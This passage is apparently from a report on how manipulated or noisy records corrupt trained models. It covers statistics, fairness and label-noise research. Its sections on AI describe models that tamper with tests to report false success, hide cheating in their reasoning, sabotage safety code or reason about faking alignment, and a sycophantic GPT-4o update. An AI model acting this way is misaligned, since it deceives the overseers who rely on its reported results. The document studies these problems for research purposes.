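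A pass-or-fail bonus greatly reduces the value of extra checks. With such a bonus, the company's loss from not being able to see effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where *n* is the number of hidden questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the loss by a little more than half. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that if pay instead rises steadily with measured quality, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the same change cuts it by three-quarters. As with the eight-minute ambulance target, a single threshold gives people little reason to exceed it.

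The hidden questions also have to look ordinary. In an experiment with 90 annotators, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared realistic questions with obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. People who failed a realistic question were much less accurate on the rest of the work than people who passed them all. The obvious checks were worse at separating accurate annotators from inaccurate ones. An annotator who recognises a check can answer only that item carefully, which makes the quality record as unreliable as the labels.

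These studies measured or modelled the annotators' work but did not test how the careless labels affected a trained model. Other researchers have tested the effect of wrong labels by deliberately swapping preference labels before training.

### Users' approval and the sycophantic GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

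The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

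Users recorded this feedback, and they had almost nothing to gain from a false click. A thumbs-up meant that someone liked an answer, and presumably they did. The clicks were a poor proxy for the quality of an answer because people can sincerely like an answer that encourages a bad decision, and they click before they find out how the decision turns out. Training changed the answers, and the users' real reactions changed with them, but nobody manipulated the record. An auditor who asked every user whether they had meant their click would have found nothing to correct. Paying people to click thumbs-up on a company's answers would have been manipulation.

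The trial before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable numbers from users. It later promised to add such a test and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

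### Models that falsify their own test results

Automatic tests aren't affected by fatigue or flattery, as human raters can be, but their results can still be manipulated. In many programming tasks, the model can edit files that affect the test and make it report success without doing the task. The model is then recording its own result, and the reward for passing gives it an incentive to misreport. A false pass is a manipulated record in the strict sense, because the recorded result changes while the program remains broken. Reinforcement learning makes any rewarded behaviour more frequent, so this can happen without the model wanting anything.

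Researchers call this *reward hacking*, a broader term for earning a reward without doing what the designers intended. Some reward hacking leaves the records accurate. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on one of its models, describes coding agents that were supposed to repair software faults but looked up published fixes instead. The repaired programs worked, so the passing test results were accurate, and they were misleading only as evidence that the model could find the faults itself. Xiaomi's countermeasures included preparing the training tasks to deal with leaked solutions and adding alignment data at an earlier stage of training.

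Before such cheating became a common problem in training, researchers studied it with artificial examples. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, considered an AI system that interferes with several measurements at once, so that all of them wrongly indicate success. They divided their examples into two sets:

- *Trusted* examples were simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements always matched the truth.
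- *Untrusted* examples were harder, and some of their measurements were false. The detection methods could use the measurements but not the true answers.

The task was to rank real successes above false ones among cases in which every measurement was positive. A score of 0.5 was equivalent to guessing, and 1 was a perfect ranking. One of the four datasets consisted of short programs in which a robber might steal a diamond from a vault and leave the measurements looking normal. Of its untrusted training examples, 40 per cent were real successes and 10 per cent were false ones, so 20 per cent of apparent successes were false. The other three datasets consisted of stories about an AI system with a profit target, edited passages of text, and functions that could pass their tests and still be wrong.

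Several methods used the internal activity of a model that had learned to predict the measurements. One learned to recognise examples in which the measurements disagreed, because failed tampering might resemble successful tampering. Four methods beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, and some did on the stories and the edited text. None did on the functions, the closest of the four datasets to a problem that developers actually faced. All the methods fell short of a model trained on the true answers. The researchers had written the discrepancies into the data, so the benchmark could test detection but not show how a model comes to tamper.

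In later studies, the models themselves can cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tests that contradict the task, so a model can pass only by cheating. Some leading models did so in up to 76 per cent of cases on one version. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which the model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the files that define and check it. The researchers can easily compute whether the answer is right, so they know exactly which passes are false.

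Khalifa and colleagues first had OpenAI's o4-mini solve about 16,000 puzzles, and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. Keeping only passing solutions is a common way to clean training data, but it cannot remove a falsified pass. About 1.2 per cent of the solutions they kept were false successes, which o4-mini had produced without being told to cheat. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate the solutions they had kept, and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the test.

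Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. After imitating the contaminated solutions, several of the others did too, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which came to cheat on 96 per cent of puzzles. Llama3.1-8B still hardly cheated. In separate runs with 2,000 examples each, cheating started sooner when the share of false successes was 10 or 20 per cent than when it was 5 per cent.

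In the clinic regression, a misreporting rate of 1.2 per cent would lower the weight on a diagnosis by only 1.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify the same rate because it rewards every pass, which makes the behaviour that produced the pass more common. Suppose a pass earns one point, and a model solves half its puzzles honestly but always passes when it tampers. Honest attempts then average half a point, compared with a full point for tampering, so each round of training favours tampering. A few imitated examples of tampering are enough to start this process.

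The cheating also spread to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of these problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's apparently successful solutions that involved cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. These figures are less certain than those for the puzzles because another AI model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial.

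### From cheating on tests to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that the effects could reach well beyond programming. They gave a model knowledge of some ways to cheat, either through specially written training documents or through its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that were open to those cheats, and tested it in situations unrelated to passing tests.

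As the model learned to cheat, its other behaviour also worsened. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it produced reasoning about pretending to be aligned with its developers' aims in half of its responses. It also cooperated with malicious users. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. One interpretation is that a model learns from its own cheating that it is the sort of character that cheats.

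Attempts to repeat the result in 2026 had mixed success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, nearly every attempt was a cheat by the end. Misalignment rose in those runs as cheating became more common, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. The misalignment tests included one in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules and one in which it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system.

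Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, got a different result with two other open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. Both learned a wide range of cheats and used some of them on new tasks. But their scores on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Repeatedly telling a model during training that cheating was evil, then rewarding it for cheating anyway, didn't produce wider misalignment either.

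Training these models to imitate insecure code made them misaligned, so they were capable of misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their varied tasks taught the models separate tricks instead of a general character. They also gave the models no documents about cheating beforehand, and such documents may have linked cheating with malice in Anthropic's model. Almost all their tasks involved software, which could have kept the effect narrow. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

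Models differ even in whether learning one cheat leads them to use others. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models used unfamiliar loopholes more often after training only if the researchers asked them to cheat, while GPT-OSS models did so without being asked. Falsified test results can evidently cause wider misalignment in some models, but they don't always do so. Published results may also exaggerate how common this effect is. One reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's work replied that several earlier attempts to produce it had failed and gone unpublished.

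### Remedies and their side effects

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding false successes. Khalifa and colleagues compared several approaches on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that had cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles. All of them brought cheating below 20 per cent, but their effects on honest work differed widely.

| Remedy | Effect on correctly solved puzzles |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to tamper | fell to zero |
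| Milder instruction not to tamper | settled near 40% |
| Telling the model to cheat during training only | fell, then partly recovered |
| Smaller reward for a false success | recovered and kept rising |
| Removing false successes before imitation | reached about 78% |

Removing the false successes worked best and kept cheating close to zero, but it required knowing the right answer to every puzzle in the imitation data. Reducing the reward for false successes requires only a way to detect that the model has changed a file it shouldn't have. The reward can stay above zero. If a false success gets a quarter of a point, honest work scores higher on average once the model can solve more than a quarter of the puzzles. The largest penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38 to 15 per cent.

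Hidden cheating is harder to penalise. Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers in which a model at first cheated openly. Under stronger optimisation pressure, it still cheated at a high rate but hid its plan when writing out its reasoning.

*Inoculation prompting* means telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable. The aim is to prevent wider misalignment, even if the cheating continues. If the instructions permit cheating, a model that cheats is not disobeying anyone, so training is less likely to make it generalise to other bad behaviour. In the Anthropic study, this reduced wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model cheated more than 99 per cent of the time. Jose and Stastny confirmed the benefit with inoculated models that cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. They also mention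 an earlier replication that found no measurable benefit.

The researchers then tried to give a model the same permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find faults. The model's responses then approved of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had received neither the documents nor inoculation. The model's responses about cheating were therefore a poor predictor of how later training would change it.

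A remedy can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but requested answers in a format that resembled the code, 22 per cent were misaligned. Training on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples left a similar hidden problem, which an audit that used only the standard questions would miss.

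Inoculation also left hidden triggers. Harmless instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could set off misaligned behaviour, as could instructions with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model trained on answers it had written or on examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to how developers normally use reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models by imitation rather than on test results, so it is uncertain how much of the problem would remain in practice.

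### Correct labels that still increased cheating

Removing every false success may not be enough if the remaining examples carry traces of cheating. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems that each included one incorrect test. The model could pass every test only by adding a special case for the incorrect one. When the researchers generated solutions with an instruction that encouraged this, the model cheated 28 per cent of the time. They kept only the honest solutions and checked them with an AI judge and by hand, which left 146.

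They then trained the model on these solutions but removed the instruction that had encouraged cheating. The model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction during training, it cheated less, as one would expect from training on honest examples.

The likely reason is that the solutions included the model's reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages and stated an intention to pass them in about a third, even though every final answer was honest. With no instruction to explain this attention to the tests, the model learned it as part of its normal approach. Inoculation prompting instead supplies an instruction that explains the bad behaviour, which makes the model less likely to repeat it once the instruction is removed.

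No record in this experiment was false, so a perfect check of the labels would not have helped. The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today, and they didn't test training on the answers without the reasoning. The result also depended on how a model behaved before training. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same 146 solutions, but still more than when the training kept the original instruction.

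## Why good test scores do not reveal the corruption

Researchers could count the cheating on arithmetic puzzles because they knew the right answer to every puzzle. A police department that forecasts assaults has only its crime file, so it usually tests the forecast on held-out records from the same file. In the ambulance example, a model passed such a test by reproducing the dispatcher's alterations. Under four conditions that are common in practice, neither a larger file nor a more sophisticated method can expose the alterations.

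### The conditions that hide manipulation

The argument has four premises:

1. The held-out test uses records from the same source as the training data.
2. The test scores the model on how well it predicts the record, not the thing recorded.
3. The manipulation depends on the features of each case, in a way that the model's builders don't know.
4. Nobody has an independent measure of the target quantity.

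If all four hold, different accounts of what really happened can fit the data equally well, and a good test score gives no reason to prefer the true one.

Holding records out for testing does not remove the errors in them. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that trains a model to predict job applicants' future performance reviews, then checks the model's fairness against held-out reviews. If managers underrate one group of employees, they underrate them in those reviews too, so an unfair model can pass. *The Achilles' Heel of AI* (Cook and Klawa, 2025) reports an experiment that put the same artificial labelling errors into both the training data and the test data. Measured accuracy stayed high even with 25 per cent of the labels wrong. The paper gives few details of the method, and one author works for a company that sells data labelling,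 so the experiment is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

A test against the record can also favour the worse of two models. In the ambulance example, 40 of 100 calls took under eight minutes and 30 took eight to nine, and the dispatcher marked all 70 as on time. Suppose one model predicts perfectly which calls take under eight minutes, and another predicts perfectly which take under nine. The eight-minute model is right about all 100 calls, but it matches only 70 of the labels because the other 30 are false. The nine-minute model is wrong about those 30 calls but matches every label, so a builder who goes by test scores will choose it.

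The premise about features is essential because a test can still be useful despite some kinds of error. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a test with wrong labels can still identify the best classifier if the chance of each error depends only on the true category and the correct label remains the most common one. Im and Grigas cite another safe case, where the error rate varies with the features but errors are equally likely in both directions.

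Manipulation for gain usually meets neither condition. The dispatcher alters only near misses, and always to "on time". Even without manipulation, judgements of AI answers tend to violate the simpler condition. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), errors in these judgements typically depend on the example, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

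An independent measure, even an imperfect one, could reveal the corruption. The survey of English emergency patients, for example, revealed a gap that the hospitals' own figures could not have shown. Such measures are often missing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) point out in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure neither outcomes nor inputs perfectly, so a model can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them.

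### Two worlds with the same file

Suppose the district called North, whose officers filed 40 of 100 assaults as lesser offences, records 60 assaults and 240 lesser offences every year. A district that had 60 assaults and 240 lesser offences and filed them all correctly could also produce those records, so the file alone cannot show whether any assaults were downgraded.

| | Honest officers | Officers who downgrade |
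|---|---|---|
| Actual assaults | 60 | 100 |
| Actual lesser offences | 240 | 200 |
| Assaults filed as lesser offences | 0 | 40 |
| Assaults in the file | 60 | 60 |
| Lesser offences in the file | 240 | 240 |
| Model's forecast of assaults | 60 | 60 |
| Error against held-out records | 0 | 0 |
| Error against actual assaults | 0 | 40 too few |

Any training method, test or filter that uses only the file receives the same input in both worlds, so it must produce the same output. A forecast of 60 is right in one world and 40 too low in the other, while a forecast of 80 is off by 20 in both. No forecast is right in both worlds, and nothing in the file shows which one is real. The number of assaults is therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions do not determine a single value for it.

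The proof assumes the reader has no outside knowledge. Someone who knew that North has about 200 lesser offences a year would suspect the figure of 240. A reader would also suspect a lesser offence whose entry mentions a broken jaw, but only if they already knew that lesser offences rarely involve broken jaws.

The same problem arises with yes-or-no labels. *Convex and Non-Convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2020) shows that two different truths can produce the same records if the error rates may depend on the features. In its example, among cases of a certain kind, recorders either hide a third of real events, or hide none but invent an event in a third of the cases where none occurred. Suppose the file shows the event in half of these cases. If recorders hide events, the true rate is 75 per cent, since two-thirds of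 75 is 50. If they invent events, the true rate is 25 per cent, since a third of the remaining 75 per cent adds another 25.

Assumptions can make the truth identifiable, but the answer depends on those assumptions being right. Song and colleagues note that if the error rates are the same for all features, an analyst can estimate them by assuming that the true chance of an event follows a logistic curve. If the real relationship differs even slightly from that curve, the estimated error rates can be very different.

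### The smallest possible error

A two-worlds argument also lies behind the unavoidable error that Im and Grigas proved. Their theorem gives its size. For any method trained only on the recorded labels, there is some situation in which it makes more errors than the best possible classifier by at least:

extra error = ρ ÷ 16

Here ρ is an upper limit on the chance that a recorder hides an event plus the chance that a recorder invents one. If ρ is 0.4, the extra error is at least 2.5 percentage points. Adding records cannot lower this minimum, because the formula does not depend on the number of records.

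The proof uses three kinds of case, which could be three villages. Ambulances are always on time in the first village and always late in the second, and the labels for both may be perfectly reliable. The third village is the difficult one. With ρ at 0.4, the two worlds are:

- Ambulances arrive on time for 62.5 per cent of calls, and the dispatcher marks a fifth of those as late.
- Ambulances arrive on time for 37.5 per cent of calls, and the dispatcher marks a fifth of the late ones as on time.

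The file shows 50 per cent on time either way. The best prediction for the village is "on time" in one world and "late" in the other, so a model can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it mispredicts 62.5 per cent of that village's calls instead of 37.5 per cent. The reliable labels from the other two villages do not help, because the dispatcher's error rate there can differ from the rate in the third village.

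This is a worst case, and many files of manipulated records will do less harm. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, work out where the harm occurs for yes-or-no labels by comparing how far the recorded and true chances of an event are from 50 per cent. If a village's true on-time rate is 80 per cent and the file shows 90, both rates are above 50 per cent, and a model can learn the right prediction. If the true rate is 40 per cent and the file shows 70, the rates are on opposite sides of 50 per cent, and the records contain no usable signal about the right prediction.

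The share of cases with a weak or absent signal limits what any method trained only on the records can guarantee. If that share may be as high as 10 per cent, no such method can guarantee an extra error below 5 points. Given enough data, ordinary training that ignores the label errors can guarantee an extra error of at most about 10 points, so more elaborate methods have little room to improve on it without further information. Zhu and colleagues tested this approach in practice by training a simple classifier on features that another model had learned without labels. They ignored the label errors and got the best results then available on the human-labelled CIFAR photographs.

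These results concern only which of two answers is more likely. Manipulation that leaves the likelier answer unchanged can still distort an estimate of how likely it is. In the village where the file shows 90 per cent of ambulances arriving on time, the model makes the right yes-or-no prediction, but a planner who uses it to estimate how many will be late will expect half the true number.

### Swapped preference labels

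A test can miss corruption even when its own labels are unaltered. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) reports an experiment on reward models that used 160,800 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic collection. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the pairs. At 50 per cent, the labels carry no information about which answer was originally chosen.

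Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version. One used DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the other Gemma, which has 2 billion. Wu repeated every training run from different random starting points, five times for DeBERTa and three for Gemma. All the models then ranked the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels Wu never swapped.

For DeBERTa, test accuracy hardly changed until the corruption was severe:

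| Labels swapped | Fall in test accuracy (percentage points) | Detection by comparison with a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% |

The last column shows how often a standard statistical test found a difference between one corrupted model and one trained on the original labels.

The reward signal deteriorated much sooner than accuracy. Wu measured it as the average gap between a model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. Using a curve fitted to the results, Wu estimated that swapping 16.3 per cent of labels halves the gap for DeBERTa, while Gemma's gap halves at 32.6 per cent. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay high while the gap shrinks. In the coin-tossing example, careless annotators likewise cut the gap by about half without changing which answer ranked first.

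Many rankings also changed with little effect on accuracy. At 10 per cent corruption, DeBERTa ranked 11.3 per cent of the test pairs differently from the clean model, but its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. About 6.1 per cent of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5.2 per cent from wrong to right.

To test whether the damage affected decisions, Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from a growing number of these answers, and the clean reward model scored the selection. The clean model's selections improved the score by 0.335. At 50 per cent corruption the improvement was effectively zero, so the reward model did no better than choosing at random. Yet the scores it gave its selections kept rising as the number of answers grew. This would happen with any scoring rule, since the highest of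 64 scores is almost always higher than the highest of eight. A developer who watched only those scores would think selection was working.

The judge in this part was the clean model, a reward model trained on the original labels, so the results favour it. Those labels were also far from perfect, because Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators only about 63 per cent of the time.

Most of Wu's swaps were random, and none were manipulation, because nobody gained from them. In a further test, Wu swapped 30 per cent of the labels according to how hard the pairs were to tell apart. Swapping labels on the hardest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping them on the easiest pairs left it largely intact. Concentrated errors can therefore be much worse than the random results suggest, but a recorder who altered labels for gain would choose them by what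 they stood to gain, not by difficulty.

Random swaps have no pattern that a model could learn, so putting them in the test set as well would lower the measured accuracy. If a tenth of the test labels were wrong at random, a model that ranks 66 per cent of pairs correctly would score about 63 per cent. Manipulation that follows a pattern can raise the measured accuracy, as it did for the nine-minute ambulance model.

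Wu also detected the corruption at every level, including 10 per cent, by comparing five models trained on swapped labels with five trained on clean ones. A company that has only the corrupted file can't do this, because it has neither labels known to be clean nor a clean model for comparison. Returning to the annotators may not help much. In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to notice the switch in 91 per cent of 200 trials.

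Wu also recounts a real case in which a programming error affected the scores in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated AI answers. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. The error was found only through manual inspection, months after the collection's release.

### More data and larger models

More records of the same kind make a wrong estimate more precise and the analyst more confident in it. Suppose North records about 60 assaults a year. Because of chance variation, one year of records gives the long-run average of recorded assaults only to within about 15 either way. With 25 years of records, the margin shrinks to about 3. The true figure is 100, which is outside both ranges.

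Adding features to a model can improve its test score while making its predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, studied models that predict arrests as a proxy for crime. They simulated people whose chance of arrest depended on both their behaviour and how heavily the police patrolled their neighbourhood. One model used only past arrests, and a second also used the neighbourhood. The second model always predicted future arrests better, but it predicted future crime worse when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour.

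Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer crimes for the same record, and so is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule that model builders should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is linked in opposite directions to the true outcome (here, offending) and the proxy (arrest). Applying the rule requires knowing how the feature relates to the true outcome, which the file doesn't show. If the errors are independent random noise, the usual advice to include more information generally holds.

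Something similar could happen with downgraded assaults. A forecasting model whose inputs include the station that filed each report can learn how much each station downgrades, which will make its predictions of the recorded data more accurate.

Larger models seem to tolerate random errors better. It took about twice as much corruption to halve Gemma's reward signal as to halve DeBERTa's, although the two models also differ in design. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a standard test, when half of its training labels were arbitrary, compared with 0.843 when it was trained on the original labels.

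When errors follow a pattern, a larger model can learn that pattern more exactly. Cook and Klawa describe a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, who found that on average more than 3 per cent of the labels in well-known test sets were wrong. Larger models often appeared more accurate than smaller ones because they had learned to repeat systematic labelling errors.

A model's earlier training may matter more than its size. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 2,048 reasoning problems, some with deliberately wrong answer keys. For each of these, the researchers collected 96 answers from the model and made its most common wrong answer the "correct" one. Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems. Qwen models still did well on new problems even when almost all the answer keys were wrong. One possible explanation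 is that the Qwen models already had the relevant skills, and the wrong keys did little to displace them. Their earlier training would then have been an independent source of information, which a model of North's assaults is unlikely to have.

### Removing outliers and inspecting the model

Filters that remove unusual records work when the false entries are scattered among many true ones. If most entries of a certain kind are false, the true ones look unusual. Suppose that of 30 ambulance calls that took eight to nine minutes, the usual dispatcher falsely marked 27 as on time and a weekend substitute correctly marked three as late. A filter that removes records labeled differently from similar cases will remove the substitute's three. The model then fits the remaining records perfectly, and its test score rises if the builders filter the test records in the same way.

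*AlleNoise* (2024), a text-classification benchmark with real labelling errors, measures this problem by checking how often a model predicts the same wrong label for wrongly labelled records kept out of training. A high rate means the model has learned the errors as a pattern and not just memorised individual entries. But calculating the rate requires knowing which labels are wrong, so a builder with only the manipulated file cannot use it.

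Inspecting the model to see which features it relies on also cannot reveal which world is real, because the files are identical in both worlds and so are the models fitted to them. The clinic example had the same difficulty, since a weight of $8,000 could mean either that a fifth of the diagnoses were false or that the condition was milder.

Such signs can be ambiguous even when they do change. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 in the clean DeBERTa model to 0.22 at 10 per cent corruption and 0.29 at 30 per cent. Someone who saw only the 0.22 would have trouble telling whether corruption caused it, because the clean model also favoured longer answers.

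Inspection is more useful when the inspector knows something that the records do not contain. The researchers whose stroke model relied on colonoscopies recognised the problem because they knew from medicine that a colonoscopy does not cause strokes.

### How much manipulation would overturn a conclusion

Even when nobody can measure the manipulation, analysts can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how much of it would change their conclusion. If South records all of its 100 assaults and North records 60, South has more assaults unless North hides at least 40 per cent of its own. If North recorded 95, hiding 5 per cent would make the districts equal. The conclusion that South is more violent is much safer in the first case, although neither calculation shows whether North hides anything.

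*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) developed this approach for scores that predict whether offenders will reoffend. Developers train and test such scores on new arrests because nobody observes all new crimes. The gap between crimes and arrests need not involve manipulation, but the method works for any hidden events. The main quantity is α, the share of people in a group who reoffended without a new arrest.

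Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people are arrested again, and that a score had rated 200 of them as high risk, along with 120 of the other 600. Now let α be 6 per cent, so that 60 of those 600 did reoffend. The true error rates depend on how the score had rated these 60 people:

| | Based on arrests | If all 60 were rated high risk | If none were rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-offenders rated high risk | 20% (120/600) | 11% (60/540) | 22% (120/540) |
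| Reoffenders rated low risk | 50% (200/400) | 43% (200/460) | 57% (260/460) |

The last two columns give the limits. Without further assumptions, any value between them is compatible with the data.

Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be rated high risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was *calibrated*, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of new arrests. For simplicity, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that there were no false arrests and that only white defendants had hidden offences. They acknowledge this is implausible and show how to drop the assumption about white defendants.

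The finding of calibration was fragile. Twenty hidden white reoffenders would be enough to overturn it if they all scored 8 out of 10. When Fogliato and colleagues limited how many could be hidden at any one score, it took 30. Under another standard test of calibration, some patterns of hidden offending overturned the finding when α was 4 per cent, and every pattern did at about 7 per cent.

The score's overall accuracy was also uncertain. One common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-offender, where guessing would give 0.5. Judged by arrests, this chance was about 0.69 for white defendants. It could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 if α was 5 per cent, and from 0.51 to 0.84 if α was 12 per cent.

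Undetected offences can also overturn an unfavourable finding. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. Of 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 had a recorded new offence. If another 1,001 had reoffended undetected (6.9 per cent of all white reoffenders), with a particular spread of scores, the score could have passed the same test.

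Fawkes and colleagues generalised this into a method that computes the limits automatically, and it reproduced the COMPAS results exactly. They applied it to 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. Small amounts of bias often made the fairness checks uninformative, especially when several kinds occurred together. In one example, with up to 5 per cent of labels wrong and 5 per cent of people missing from the data, the possible unfairness reached the measure's maximum. The most robust check tests whether the model gives each group favourable predictions at the same rate. False outcomes cannot distort this check because it doesn't use the recorded outcomes, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the predictions are right.

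These limits describe the worst possible arrangement of the errors, which may be very unlikely. Analysts can narrow them by adding assumptions. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that hidden offending in the COMPAS data did not depend on people's other features, the share of reoffenders whom the score missed became fully identifiable. They warn that an unrealistic assumption of this kind creates false confidence, and recommend first calculating the limits with as few assumptions as possible. The independence assumption would be hard to defend for manipulated records, because recorders have reasons to alter some cases and not others.

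## Detecting manipulation in the records

A file can look the same whether or not anyone has altered it, so detecting manipulation requires information that the file doesn't contain. This could be knowledge of how honest records would look, a separate measurement of the same thing, other recorders' entries for similar cases, or later events that show which entries were true. Each kind of information supports a different method, with its own weak point.

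### Spikes just past a threshold

When a reward depends on meeting a threshold, altered records pile up where it is just met, as the English ambulance times did at eight minutes. Economists call this *bunching*. To estimate from a spike how many records were altered, an analyst needs to know how many would have fallen there without manipulation. Analysts usually assume that the unmanipulated counts would rise and fall smoothly.

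Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, applied this method to the Regents exams, which high school students in New York State must pass to graduate. Scores run from 0 to 100, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65, and for most of the period they studied, teachers at the student's own school did the grading. Using about 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010, they proceeded as follows:

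1. They counted the exams at each score.
2. They set aside the scores around each cutoff that a teacher could plausibly have changed, starting five points below it.
3. They fitted a smooth curve to the remaining counts and used it to predict how many exams should have had the scores they set aside.
4. They measured the shortfall below the cutoff and the surplus at or just above it. Each inflated exam moves from one group to the other, so the two should be about equal, and they took the average.

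By this estimate, teachers inflated about 6 per cent of all the exams, and 44 per cent of those within reach of a cutoff. The spikes shrank by about 80 per cent in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams scored just below passing. They disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

A spike is evidence of manipulation only if nothing else could have caused it. An ambulance crew that drove faster as the eight-minute limit approached would also produce a spike, but its recorded times would be accurate. New York's students could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only graders had the charts that convert raw points into final scores.

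Bunching also reveals only manipulation that depends on the threshold. If teachers had marked every exam five points too high, the whole curve would have shifted and stayed smooth. An insurer that earns more for every added diagnosis has no threshold to aim for, so its records may not show a spike. And the method estimates how many scores teachers inflated but not which ones, so someone preparing the file to train a model can't use it to find and delete the false scores.

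People may manipulate records even when they are not paid for results, so checking only those who are paid can miss manipulation. Dee and colleagues found that school ratings, performance pay and graduation rules could not explain the pattern. They think many teachers were trying to spare students the consequences of failing.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Teachers who change answers can leave traces even when there is no cutoff. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for these traces in Chicago's public schools, where children took annual multiple-choice tests in reading and three areas of mathematics. They had every child's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000 and combined two indicators of cheating.

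One indicator is an unusual swing in scores. Cheating raises a class's scores without teaching the children anything, so the gain should vanish the next year unless their new teachers cheat too. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest) and calculated:

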